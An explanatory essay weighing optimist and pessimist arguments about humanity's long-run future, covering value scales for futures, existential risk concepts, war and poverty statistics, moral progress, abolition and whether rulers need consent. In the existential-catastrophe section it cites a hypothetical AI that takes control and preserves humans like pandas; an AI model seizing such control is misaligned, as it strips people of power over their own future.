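# Will the long-run future be utopian or catastrophic? The arguments of optimists and pessimists

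## What counts as a utopian or a catastrophic future?

Philosophers, economists and forecasters disagree about whether humanity's long-run future is more likely to be very good or disastrous. Optimists point out that past centuries brought progress, that rulers need the cooperation of the people they rule, and that people aim at good outcomes more often than bad ones. Pessimists reply that new technology could remove these grounds for optimism, that a few decisions could settle the outcome permanently, and that few possible futures would be great. Some of the disagreement is about words, because "utopian" and "catastrophic" have no settled meaning and "more likely" can refer to several comparisons. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still give different answers.

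In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) puts humanity's age at about 200,000 years and notes that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions more. If people learned to reach other worlds, they could have trillions. Longtermism is the view that effects on this long-run future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Strong longtermism, as *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines it, holds that these effects are the most important feature of the most important decisions people make today.

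Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, the arrival of AGI is one of the moments when a distribution of power or a set of values might become effectively permanent. If so, events within the lifetimes of people now alive could shape the next billion years.

### A scale for futures

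*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out a scale for the value of possible futures. The paper comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity has a value of 0, and the best feasible future has a value of 1, or 100 in the percentages used below. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which is roughly the best of 10,000 equally probable courses of history. That future need not be perfect, and an even better one could score above 100.

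Comparisons with gambles determine the values in between. If a peaceful and prosperous future is exactly as good as a lottery with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 30. Similarly, a bad future has a value of −50 if extinction is exactly as good as a lottery with a one-in-three chance of the best feasible future and a two-in-three chance of that bad future. These comparisons concern which prospect is better, and a person can rank a gamble higher while thinking it very wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

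The classes of future then look like this:

| Class of future | Value |
|---|---|
| Near-best future (eutopia) | 90 or more |
| Mostly-great future | 50 or more |
| Mediocre future | above 0.1 and below 50 |
| Catastrophic future | 0.1 or less, including everything below zero |
| Anti-eutopia | about as far below zero as any future that could feasibly come about |

The classes overlap at the ends, so a near-best future is also mostly-great and an anti-eutopia is also catastrophic. "Utopian" is shorthand for any future with a value of 50 or more. The thresholds of 90 and 50 come from Moorhouse and MacAskill. The 0.1 threshold follows MacAskill (2025) in *Better Futures*. In its supplement, he and Philip Trammell count a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

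None of these lines marks a natural break. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a rise from 10 to 20 adds exactly as much value as a rise from 45 to 55, although only the latter turns a mediocre future into a mostly-great one. The mediocre class is also very wide, and its name can mislead. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live wonderfully happy and free lives, bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Most people would call that utopian. Whether it reaches 50 depends on how much better the best feasible future would be, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect it would be much better.

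They admit that this suspicion has an uncomfortable implication. If the common-sense utopia scores below 50, then a 60% chance of a near-best future with a 40% chance of extinction is a better prospect than a guarantee of the common-sense utopia. Few people find this obvious, but ordinary intuition does not settle the matter. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports the intuition that no future could be good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of extinction when we could have the common-sense utopia instead. On the scale above, that intuition implies only that the common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1, which rules out classing it as catastrophic but allows any higher value up to 100.

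Each moral view has its own best feasible future, so the same world can be mostly-great on one view and catastrophic on another. Some views don't fit the scale at all, for example because they imply that certain pairs of outcomes can't be compared.

### Existential catastrophe

The older literature uses a different vocabulary, centred on events. *Existential Risks*, the paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) that gave the field its main term, defines an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition is broad, covering four categories. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches", human life goes on but never develops into a posthuman civilisation, one with abilities far beyond present human ones. In "shrieks", such a civilisation arises but realises only a very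 narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In "whimpers", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value, or keeps them only to a minuscule degree. By this definition, a rich, powerful and technically brilliant society could still be the result of an existential disaster.

Ord speaks of the loss of humanity's potential and distinguishes three permanent outcomes: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Extinction is thus not necessary for an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and preserves humans much as humans preserve giant pandas. Extinction is also not sufficient, at least if it means the end of *Homo sapiens* as a species. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential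 catastrophe*, notes that the replacement of humans by other intelligent and sentient beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

"Potential" is ambiguous, though. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best future that was possible before the takeover is still possible after it. If potential means the best that could still happen, humanity has lost none, which seems absurd. Greaves concludes that the definition should refer to expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. The exact fraction is a matter of choice, and she thinks either 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

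### Three questions in one

Expected value also helps separate three questions that someone might mean by "is the future more likely to be utopian or catastrophic?" They may be asking which kind of outcome is most likely, whether great outcomes are more likely than disastrous ones, or whether the future is good on average. The following distribution is invented, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

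| Kind of future | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly negative | 2% | −50 | −1 |
| Mediocre | 60% | 5 | +3 |
| Mostly-great | 18% | 70 | +12.6 |
| All futures | 100% | | +14.6 |

The most likely outcome is a mediocre future. Pessimists can point out that catastrophe, at 22% (20% plus 2%), is more likely than utopia, at 18%. Optimists can cite the expected value of +14.6, which is well above that of extinction, and both sides are reading the same table correctly. Most of the positive average comes from mostly-great futures, which have less than a one-in-five chance of happening.

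The three answers are also sensitive to different changes. If strongly negative futures had a value of about −780, far worse than the table assumes, the expected value would fall to zero even though every probability stayed the same. How heavily suffering should count is a dispute about values. The likeliest outcome depends on where the boundaries between classes are drawn. Splitting the mediocre class into six classes of 10% each would make near-zero futures the likeliest class without changing the underlying beliefs.

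The table also shows why it helps to distinguish catastrophic futures from existential catastrophes. An event that made the mediocre future, with its value of 5, certain would lower expected value from 14.6 to 5, a loss of about two-thirds. That loss makes the event an existential catastrophe if Greaves's threshold is set at 50%, but not if it is set at 90%. In both cases, the future that follows is good on balance and is not classed as catastrophic.

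All this would matter less if few likely futures fell in the middle of the table. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name "Dichotomy" for the idea, which it traces to Bostrom, that almost all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value. If that were right, whichever of utopia and catastrophe was more likely would also be the most likely kind of outcome overall, and reducing the risk of catastrophe would be nearly the only way to improve the long-run future. The paper rejects Dichotomy, giving as one example a world under a single immortal dictator, whose preferences could make society maximally bad, maximally good, or anything in between. Its case seems persuasive at least as a reason not to assume from the start that the future will be either utopian or catastrophic.

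Hayden Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for which the expected sum of value in humanity's future does not exist. This can happen when extreme outcomes are rare but so enormous that the average does not converge. For moral views that add up value and compare options by expected value alone, no real option would then be better than any other. The table avoids this problem only because it has four outcomes with fixed values. Figures such as +14.6 are useful for keeping questions apart, but they are not measurements.

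### Surviving and Flourishing

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future.

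The *Better Futures* supplement explains why options can be compared by multiplying the chance of surviving this century by the value of flourishing. Futures that fail to survive add almost nothing to the average value, so only surviving futures count, each weighted by its probability. The model divides the future into this century, up to 2100, and a later period of about a billion years. It assumes that present actions cannot change the chance of surviving the later period, so that chance scales every option equally and doesn't affect the comparison. Flourishing is therefore the value of a future that survives both periods.

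MacAskill illustrates the model with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which he describes as close to his own views. The expected value is 80% of 10, or 8 points out of 100. Making survival certain would raise it to 10, a gain of 2 points. Raising Flourishing to 100% would instead raise it to 80, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing to just 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

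The ratio is sensitive to the starting figures. At 95% and 5% it is 361, and at 99% and 1% it is 9,801. It can also fall below one. If someone gives humanity only a 50% chance of surviving the century but expects the survivors to reach 90% of the best feasible value, the expected value is 45 points, compared with MacAskill's 8, and improving survival could add nine times as much value as improving flourishing. MacAskill is hopeful about survival but gloomy about what follows it, and this person is the reverse, so calling either of them simply an optimist or a pessimist hides what they disagree about.

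A world full of torment counts as survival in this sense, but it lowers Flourishing. The supplement therefore places s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far, under Flourishing. If all the near-zero futures in the invented table result from disasters before 2100, the strongly negative futures likewise count as survival, and Surviving is 80%. Flourishing is then 14.6% divided by 0.8, or 18.25%, and the ratio is about 18.

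The two factors may also be correlated. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Averaged over both, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing 10%, as before. Suppose someone learns that their efforts have just prevented a catastrophe. Catastrophes are much more likely in the badly run world, so the probability that they live in that world rises to 95%, and the Flourishing they should expect falls from 10% to 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe was therefore worth about a fifth of what it first seemed. The numbers are illustrative, and MacAskill and Trammell accept that the correlation could be negative in some circumstances.

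Raising one factor sometimes lowers the other. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a choice about whether to form a strong world government. The government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarianism would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. Forming it would lower the expected value of the future whatever the starting level of Flourishing, because 100% of 0.95 is less than 99% of 1.

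The ratio of 36 compares how much value is missing under two headings, flourishing and survival, but it doesn't measure how much of that value anyone could recover. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and he claims only that work on flourishing deserves roughly the same priority as work on survival.

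## Does the historical record support optimism?

Optimists usually begin with how much life has already improved. The psychologists Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson surveyed records of pre-industrial populations in 2013 and found that nearly half of all children had died before adulthood. UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026) reports a 60% fall in child mortality since 1990. The historian James Riley estimates that global life expectancy at birth was about 32 years in 1900, and the United Nations now puts it at about 73. Around 12% of adults could read and write in 1820, according to the OECD's *How Was Life?* (2014), compared with about 87% in recent UNESCO figures.

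The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, at 2021 prices and adjusted for differences in the cost of living. Its *Poverty* page shows their number falling from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. The world's population grew by about three billion over those years, so the share of people in extreme poverty fell even faster, from more than 40% to about 10%. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* puts the 2026 number slightly higher, at 826 million.

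Progress on child mortality and extreme poverty has slowed. UNICEF estimates that child mortality fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 but has fallen by only 1.5% a year since. A child's risk of dying would halve in about 18 years at the earlier rate and in about 46 at the later one. In 2024, 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday, according to UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). The share of people in extreme poverty has fallen by only three percentage points since 2015. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, adds that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, often because of conflict and weak governance. Conditions are still improving on average, but a forecast that extended the 1990–2015 trend would have been too optimistic.

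Longer and richer lives may also not be happier. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy Reese Anthis (2022) points to a long-running American survey in which reported happiness has barely changed since 1972. But Americans were already rich in 1972, so we can learn little from the survey about how escaping extreme poverty affects happiness.

### Has war declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of nearly every kind, from homicide to war between states, has declined too. His claim about war is narrower than some critics suggest. According to the economist Michael Spagat, Pinker sees a jagged and reversible decline that mostly dates from after 1945. Pinker attributes it to changes in people's surroundings, such as trade and strong states, and thinks human nature has stayed largely the same. The historian John Lewis Gaddis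 named this period the "Long Peace" in 1986, because the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war through four decades of provocations.

The leading critics accept that battle deaths fell after the Second World War, but they ask whether the danger fell or the world was lucky. Their case rests on the heavy-tailed distribution of war sizes, in which very large wars are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If 90 of every 100 wars killed 10,000 people each, nine killed a million each, and one killed 100 million, the average war would kill about 1.1 million people, and the largest would account for 91% of all deaths. A generation that lived through 20 wars would have an 82% chance of never seeing one of the largest kind. If it saw none, its wars would kill about 100,000 people each on average, and its historians might conclude that war had become eleven times less deadly, although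 the underlying risk had not changed.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) fits a power law to the larger wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^−1.53, so the probability of a war with at least x deaths is proportional to x^−0.53. Under this fit, about 30% of the wars that exceed a given death toll also exceed ten times that toll. Human height varies far less. Clauset calculates that if Americans' heights followed the same kind of distribution, with the average unchanged, 180 million of them would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

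Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Those with at least five million casualties came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. If such conflicts arrive at random at this rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52%. At half that rate, the chance would be 72%. Sixty years without such a conflict is therefore only weak evidence that the risk has halved, because it is about 1.4 times as likely at the lower rate.

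Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data are neither for nor against a structural change in violence. Cirillo later wrote more bluntly, in *Forecasting* (2020), that "a relative peace of a few decades means nothing statistically". The calculation above supports the earlier wording better, because it shows that such a peace is some evidence, though weak. Cirillo and Taleb also estimate that the true average size of a large conflict is roughly twice the average in the record, because the worst possible war has not yet happened.

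Clauset reaches a similar result for wars between states. He counts a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated alternative histories, keeping the dates of all 95 wars and drawing their sizes at random from the historical record. About 62% of these histories contained a lull at least as long and as peaceful as the real one. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before he could confidently distinguish it from luck. On the same model, a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War has a 43% chance of happening in any century. Clauset accepts that the causes of war may have changed since 1945, but he thinks the change can't have been dramatic.

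In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined how often states started conflicts over the past 200 years, how deadly wars were and how readily they escalated. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found no long-run decline in any of the three, although states did start fewer conflicts when the Cold War ended. A review in Law & Liberty notes that the overall rate at which states started conflicts rose over the two centuries.

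Braumoeller worried most about escalation. He estimated that a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 50% chance of becoming as devastating to combatants as the 1990 Iraq War, and a 2% chance of matching the First World War. If humanity fights 50 wars in the next century, he estimated about a 13% chance that at least one will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle, which implies a chance of about 0.3% for each war.

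National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike* reports Pinker's reply that Braumoeller's count of conflicts mixes minor clashes with major wars. The cruise missiles that the United States fired into Sudan in 1998, for example, carried far less risk of escalation than its invasion of Iraq in 2003. Spagat finds Braumoeller fairly convincing on the initiation of wars but not on their size. Braumoeller detected no difference between the slopes of the power laws before and after the Second World War and treated the two distributions as identical, but a test with few large wars can easily miss a real difference. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) describes a related objection that Spagat and Pinker made to Cirillo and Taleb. They argued that nobody can conclude that the risk of war stayed the same without comparing the periods immediately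 before and after 1945.

*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, makes a comparison of this kind with broader data. Clauset and Braumoeller had relied on the Correlates of War dataset, whose list of interstate wars leaves out 19th-century wars unless Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the 19th century look more peaceful than it was. The paper instead uses Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. Up to 1950, about 1.34 of these wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. The probability of so few by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size, the same method predicts about 40, but 28 occurred. The probability of a number that low by chance is about 3%.

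The optimists' evidence is ambiguous for the largest wars. Dividing deaths by world population strengthens it, but Clauset objects that population has grown so much that this nearly always produces an apparent decline. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) also finds no decline in war sizes without this adjustment. Spagat and colleagues defend the adjustment as a measure of a person's risk of dying in battle, much like a homicide rate. Both measures are useful, but the share of humanity killed is more relevant to long-run survival. By either measure, there have been too few very large wars to show whether they have become less likely. Optimists can reasonably claim that conventional war became less frequent after 1950, but they can't claim much about the wars that could destroy civilisation.

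*UCDP* (2026), Uppsala University's summary of its conflict data programme, counts eight conflicts between states in 2025 and 65 with a state on at least one side, both the highest since the series began in 1946. It puts deaths from organised violence that year at about 244,600, while Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) gives more than 255,000 using data from the same programme. Dan Reiter's *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020) had found some hope in 17 years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people in 2025. However, the critics' argument that a few peaceful years are not good evidence of a lasting change applies equally to a few violent years.

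### Democracy

Democracy has lost more ground. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It uses data from V-Dem, a project in which more than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate political systems. Autocracies now contain 74% of the world's people, up from 50% in 2005. Most of that rise comes from India, which has about 18% of the world's population and which V-Dem classed as a democracy in 2005. Only 7% of people live in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also constrain the government effectively.

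The size of the decline depends on how countries are weighted. Democracy is back to its 1995 level, 10% below its 2012 peak, if every country counts equally, and back to its 1978 level, 30% below its 2003 peak, if countries are weighted by population. Optimists can reply that, with each country counted equally, every region is still more democratic than it was 50 years ago. Nord and colleagues also report that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed. But 44 countries are now becoming more autocratic and only 18 more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. If democracy spread partly because states needed their citizens' work, its future also depends on whether states continue to need it.

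### Harms that the averages leave out

Human welfare statistics don't cover animals. Factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), or more than eight for every person alive. Anthis considers factory farming and the suffering of wild animals the two largest sources of harm in the world today. Someone who gives animals no moral weight will reject that judgement, but factory farming is still evidence about the future, because it shows that moral concern did not spread automatically to beings without power as people became richer and better educated. Anthis expects there to be many such beings in the long-run future, for example digital minds.

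Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, doubts that the rise of states and empires was progress even for most humans. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he uses "Goliath" for a society in which some people dominate others to control their energy and labour. He argues that Goliaths arose where rulers could seize stored resources such as grain, monopolise the best weapons, and stop their subjects from leaving. As elites extracted more, inequality and infighting left these societies vulnerable to war, disease and drought. Collapse often left ordinary people better off, because they escaped taxes and forced labour. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be far worse, since states now have nuclear weapons and few people could feed themselves without a functioning economy. Optimists can answer that nearly all the gains in health and literacy came in the last 200 years,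 after most of the collapses he studies, though that is a short record compared with some 5,000 years of states.

Those two centuries also brought several close calls with nuclear war. Spagat and colleagues cite research showing that the Korean War came very close to going nuclear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and by several accounts a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped dissuade him. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Graphs of battle deaths don't show the 1962 and 1983 incidents, and it is hard to know how close either came to causing a war.

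### Survival as evidence

The fact that humanity survived all this doesn't show that the risk was low, because nobody can look back on their own extinction. Suppose the chance of extinction since the invention of nuclear weapons was 1% on 1,000 planets and 50% on another 1,000. The historians left in either group would find an unbroken record of survival, so they couldn't tell from the record alone which group their planet was in. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom warn that people who estimate the risk of such catastrophes from their own past will therefore tend to underestimate it.

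The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects that conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. The example also gives a possible reason to doubt it. About 990 of the safer planets survive but only 500 of the more dangerous ones, so a survivor picked at random would probably live on a safer planet. Philosophers dispute whether people may treat their own existence as the result of such a draw.

Eighty years of survival is weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low. If the risk were 1% a year, humanity would have a 45% chance of surviving that long, but a 63% chance of going extinct within a century. The record can count against very high annual risks, but not against lower ones that would still make a long future improbable.

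Survivorship bias is less of a problem for disasters that leave plenty of witnesses. Cirillo and Taleb find that no conflict has killed more than 19% of the world's population, and a conflict that killed 40% would still have left people to record it.

### Moral progress as a guide to the future

Optimists may accept that weapons have become more dangerous and still argue that people have become morally better. Prevailing views on slavery, civil rights and the position of women have improved over the last few hundred years, and most autocracies now at least pretend to be democratic. If this trend continued, later generations would correct today's wrongs. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these changes were improvements but consider them weak evidence that humanity will eventually agree on the right values.

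They point out that we judge the past by values we inherited from it. Whatever direction moral change had taken, people today would see their ancestors as gradually approaching their own views. We would reach different conclusions by other standards. Total utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by the total wellbeing in them, so on this view the move to smaller families may have caused an enormous loss. If the US fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, over a billion people could now be living in the US, a rich democracy.

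The causes of past progress may not last either. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider several possible reasons why liberal values spread. They may have spread because of how particular events turned out, so an industrial revolution in China or a German victory in the Second World War could have produced different modern values. Or they may have spread because they suit industrial and post-industrial economies, an advantage that could disappear if AGI made human labour worthless. Countries may also have adopted similar values to trade more easily and reduce the risk of war, which are reasons to conform whether or not the shared values are right. Anthis adds that some moral gains had non-moral motives, such as enlarging the labour supply by extending human rights.

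Even a dependable cause of progress might not correct every remaining wrong. Oppressed people have won rights by protesting, striking and building movements. Chickens can do none of these things, and people slaughter some 200 million of them a day, according to Forethought. Future designers could also create digital minds that never complain about their treatment.

### Was the abolition of slavery contingent?

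Abolition is a good test of these doubts, because almost everyone now regards it as progress and historians have long argued over its causes. Slavery was common in ancient and medieval societies across the world. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of its empire. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, and Mauritania became the last country to do so in 1981. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 50 million people were still in forced labour or forced marriage in 2021. But no country now recognises a legal right to own another person.

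In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean plantations were in decline and industrial capitalism no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade, so abolition went against Britain's economic interests. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the campaign to suppress the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income each year for sixty years.

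If economic interest did not bring about abolition, politics and moral conviction must account for more of it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown notes that many people disapproved of slavery long before anyone organised against it. He argues that organised opposition arose because the American Revolution cast doubt on Britain's moral standing, which gave opposition to slavery a new political value. Without that crisis, the movement might have started much later or taken another form. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that abolition was far from inevitable. Drescher puts more weight on mass campaigning in a society with newspapers, associations and a right to petition. Other countries could develop those conditions too, which makes abolition look less like an accident.

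Williams's explanation offers optimists little comfort because economic conditions can change, and Brown's offers little because events might have gone differently. Optimists need a moral cause that would have operated under many different circumstances. Candidates include the mass campaigning Drescher describes and resistance by enslaved people, whose revolt beginning in 1791 ended slavery in what became Haiti. Even so, Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, eight years after France had abolished it there, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in the 20th century.

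Countries did not abolish slavery independently, so the fact that nearly all of them did is weaker evidence than it seems that abolition was bound to happen. Forethought points out that many abolished it under British pressure. Brazil, for example, began to enforce its ban on importing slaves in 1850, after British warships had seized slave ships in its waters. If Britain's decision led to most of the others, they add little evidence about what would have happened without it. The historical work supports the claim that the timing of abolition was contingent better than the claim that slavery might have lasted indefinitely. A movement that started fifty years later would still have had more than a century to succeed.

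Optimists can cite improvements besides abolition, on many measures and in very different societies. Child mortality has fallen in rich and poor countries, and under democracies and dictatorships. This example also avoids the objection about inherited values, because parents wanted their children to survive well before anyone held modern liberal views. Anthis notes that the broad trend deserves particular weight if we don't know the specific reasons for progress. Reiter makes a comparable case about peace between states. He thinks trade, democracy, international institutions, mediation and deterrence all help to maintain it. Peace could therefore survive the loss of one of them.

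This reply is weaker if the improvements had a common cause. Perhaps health, schooling, incomes and political rights all advanced because industrial economies needed healthy, educated and cooperative workers. The improvements would then be one success measured in several ways, and all of them could decline if economies stopped needing such workers. Some gains would be easier to keep, since people would still know how to make vaccines and purify water. But rulers who no longer needed their subjects would have less reason to provide either.

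## Does coercive power depend on consent?

The idea that rulers need their subjects is much older than industrial economies. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1552, the French law student Étienne de la Boétie asked why so many people put up with a tyrant who "has no other power than the power they give him". A tyrant relies on other people to collect taxes, guard prisons and fight wars, and if enough of them stopped, he would have no more power than anyone else.

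Two centuries later, the philosopher David Hume reached a similar conclusion in *On Government*. He argued that subjects far outnumber their rulers, so "Force is always on the side of the governed" and rulers have to rely on opinion, by which he meant mainly the belief that a government is useful and has a right to rule. Many people obey out of fear, but Hume thought fear could not be the foundation of a government, because one man can overpower only a few others by his own strength. A tyrant frightens his subjects only because they expect other people to carry out his orders.

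Consent in this sense means willingness to cooperate, whether from belief, interest or habit. It need not involve approval, or even much choice, so rulers may need obedience that they have done nothing to deserve. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume ridicules the idea that people agree to their government by staying in the country. He argues that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and would drown if he jumped off. Almost every government Hume knew of had begun in conquest or usurpation.

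### How refusal limits a ruler

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, the political scientist Gene Sharp (1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey, their skills and knowledge, their habits and beliefs, material resources, and sanctions (punishments). All six depend on cooperation. Workers can stop work, officials can fail to carry out instructions, and soldiers and police can become lax or mutiny. Even punishment depends on cooperation, because someone has to inflict it.

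The argument is that ruling a large society by force takes many soldiers, officials and workers, each of whom can refuse. If enough refuse at once, nobody carries out the ruler's orders, including orders to punish those who refused. Rule that most of these people find intolerable is therefore unstable.

Better weapons don't obviously make rulers less dependent on consent. In *On violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) disputes the long-held expectation among writers on revolution that uprisings would become rarer as governments acquired more destructive weapons. She argues that governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, but the advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are prepared to use them. During the Hungarian revolution of 1956, weapons passed to the rebels within hours. Even a ruler who governs mainly by torture needs secret police and informers.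 Arendt allows one exception, an army of robot soldiers, which would remove the human beings who might refuse.

So far, the argument concerns only how long a government can last. It supports optimism about the long-run future only if rulers go on needing human cooperation and people can replace intolerable governments with tolerable ones faster than new tyrannies arise. Suppose a tyranny has a 2% chance each year of giving way to a tolerable government, and a tolerable government has a 1% chance each year of turning into a tyranny. In the very long run, the society would spend a third of its time under tyranny. If the 2% chance fell to 0.1%, that share would rise to 91%. Frequent revolts don't reduce the share if they only replace one tyrant with another.

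### Why people obey rulers they dislike

Hume suggests why hated governments often survive for decades even if their subjects are stronger than they are. Even the people who help a usurper to power may wish for his fall, but they don't know each other's intentions, and Hume calls this ignorance the sole cause of the usurper's security. A soldier who refuses to fire may be shot if he refuses alone but safe if his whole regiment refuses too. All the soldiers might therefore obey even if every one of them would prefer a joint refusal.

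In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) developed this into a theory of revolutions. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Their silence makes the opposition look weaker still, which gives others a reason to stay silent. A government can therefore appear unshakeable and then lose its support after the opposition appears to grow slightly.

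Suppose ten officials all want the ruler gone, but most will protest only after a certain number of others have. The first official needs nobody else. The second and third each need two others, the fourth needs three, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first official protests, and nobody joins him. But if the second becomes slightly braver and needs only one other, she joins the first, their example brings in the third, and this continues until all ten are protesting, even though nobody's opinion of the ruler has changed.

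This helps explain why revolutions often take people by surprise. A few weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution, according to an interview with Kuran in Persuasion. On 21 December 1989, Romanian officials assembled a crowd in Bucharest to applaud the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, but part of the crowd began to boo. The army changed sides the next day, and soldiers executed him on Christmas Day.

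However, a country can go a generation without a revolution that one brave official could have started, and rulers can work to keep it that way. Hume's usurper prevents open communication and gives his opponents no time to assemble. Sharp stresses independent bodies such as churches, unions, towns and professional associations, through which people can jointly refuse to obey. Without them, he writes, subjects "can be dealt with one by one". Arendt similarly argues that terror works best when people are isolated from each other, and that informers help to keep them isolated.

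Technology also affects how well subjects can resist. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, the social scientist Brian Martin (1989) points out that telephones help people to organise resistance, while television carries messages in only one direction. A community that can feed and shelter itself can also hold out longer. These conditions change from one century to the next, so subjects may not always be able to coordinate as they often have in the past.

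Some people obey simply because they have never known anything else. De la Boétie considered custom the first reason for voluntary servitude. Hume observed that a conquered nation gradually comes to regard the conqueror's family as its lawful rulers. If people can get used to bad treatment, a government may be stable because its subjects expect little. The consent argument rules out only treatment that people will not tolerate, and they can tolerate much that harms them.

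### Whose cooperation does a ruler need?

A tyrant needs some people more than others. De la Boétie describes about six favourites whom the tyrant listens to, 600 people who profit under the six, and 6,000 who hold offices under the 600. He says many more depend on those officials, so that almost as many people seem to gain from tyranny as would gain from liberty. Hume adds that a Roman emperor could drive his ordinary subjects "like brute beasts", but had to lead his bodyguards, the Praetorian Guard, by their opinion.

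Martin criticises Sharp for paying too little attention to such differences. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates, so it is hard to separate rulers from subjects. Workers may be divided by pay, status or ethnicity, and an oppressive system can still benefit many of the people it oppresses. Martin accepts that these complications could be added to Sharp's theory, but only as an afterthought. He also thinks the theory is more useful to activists than the structural theories he compares it with.

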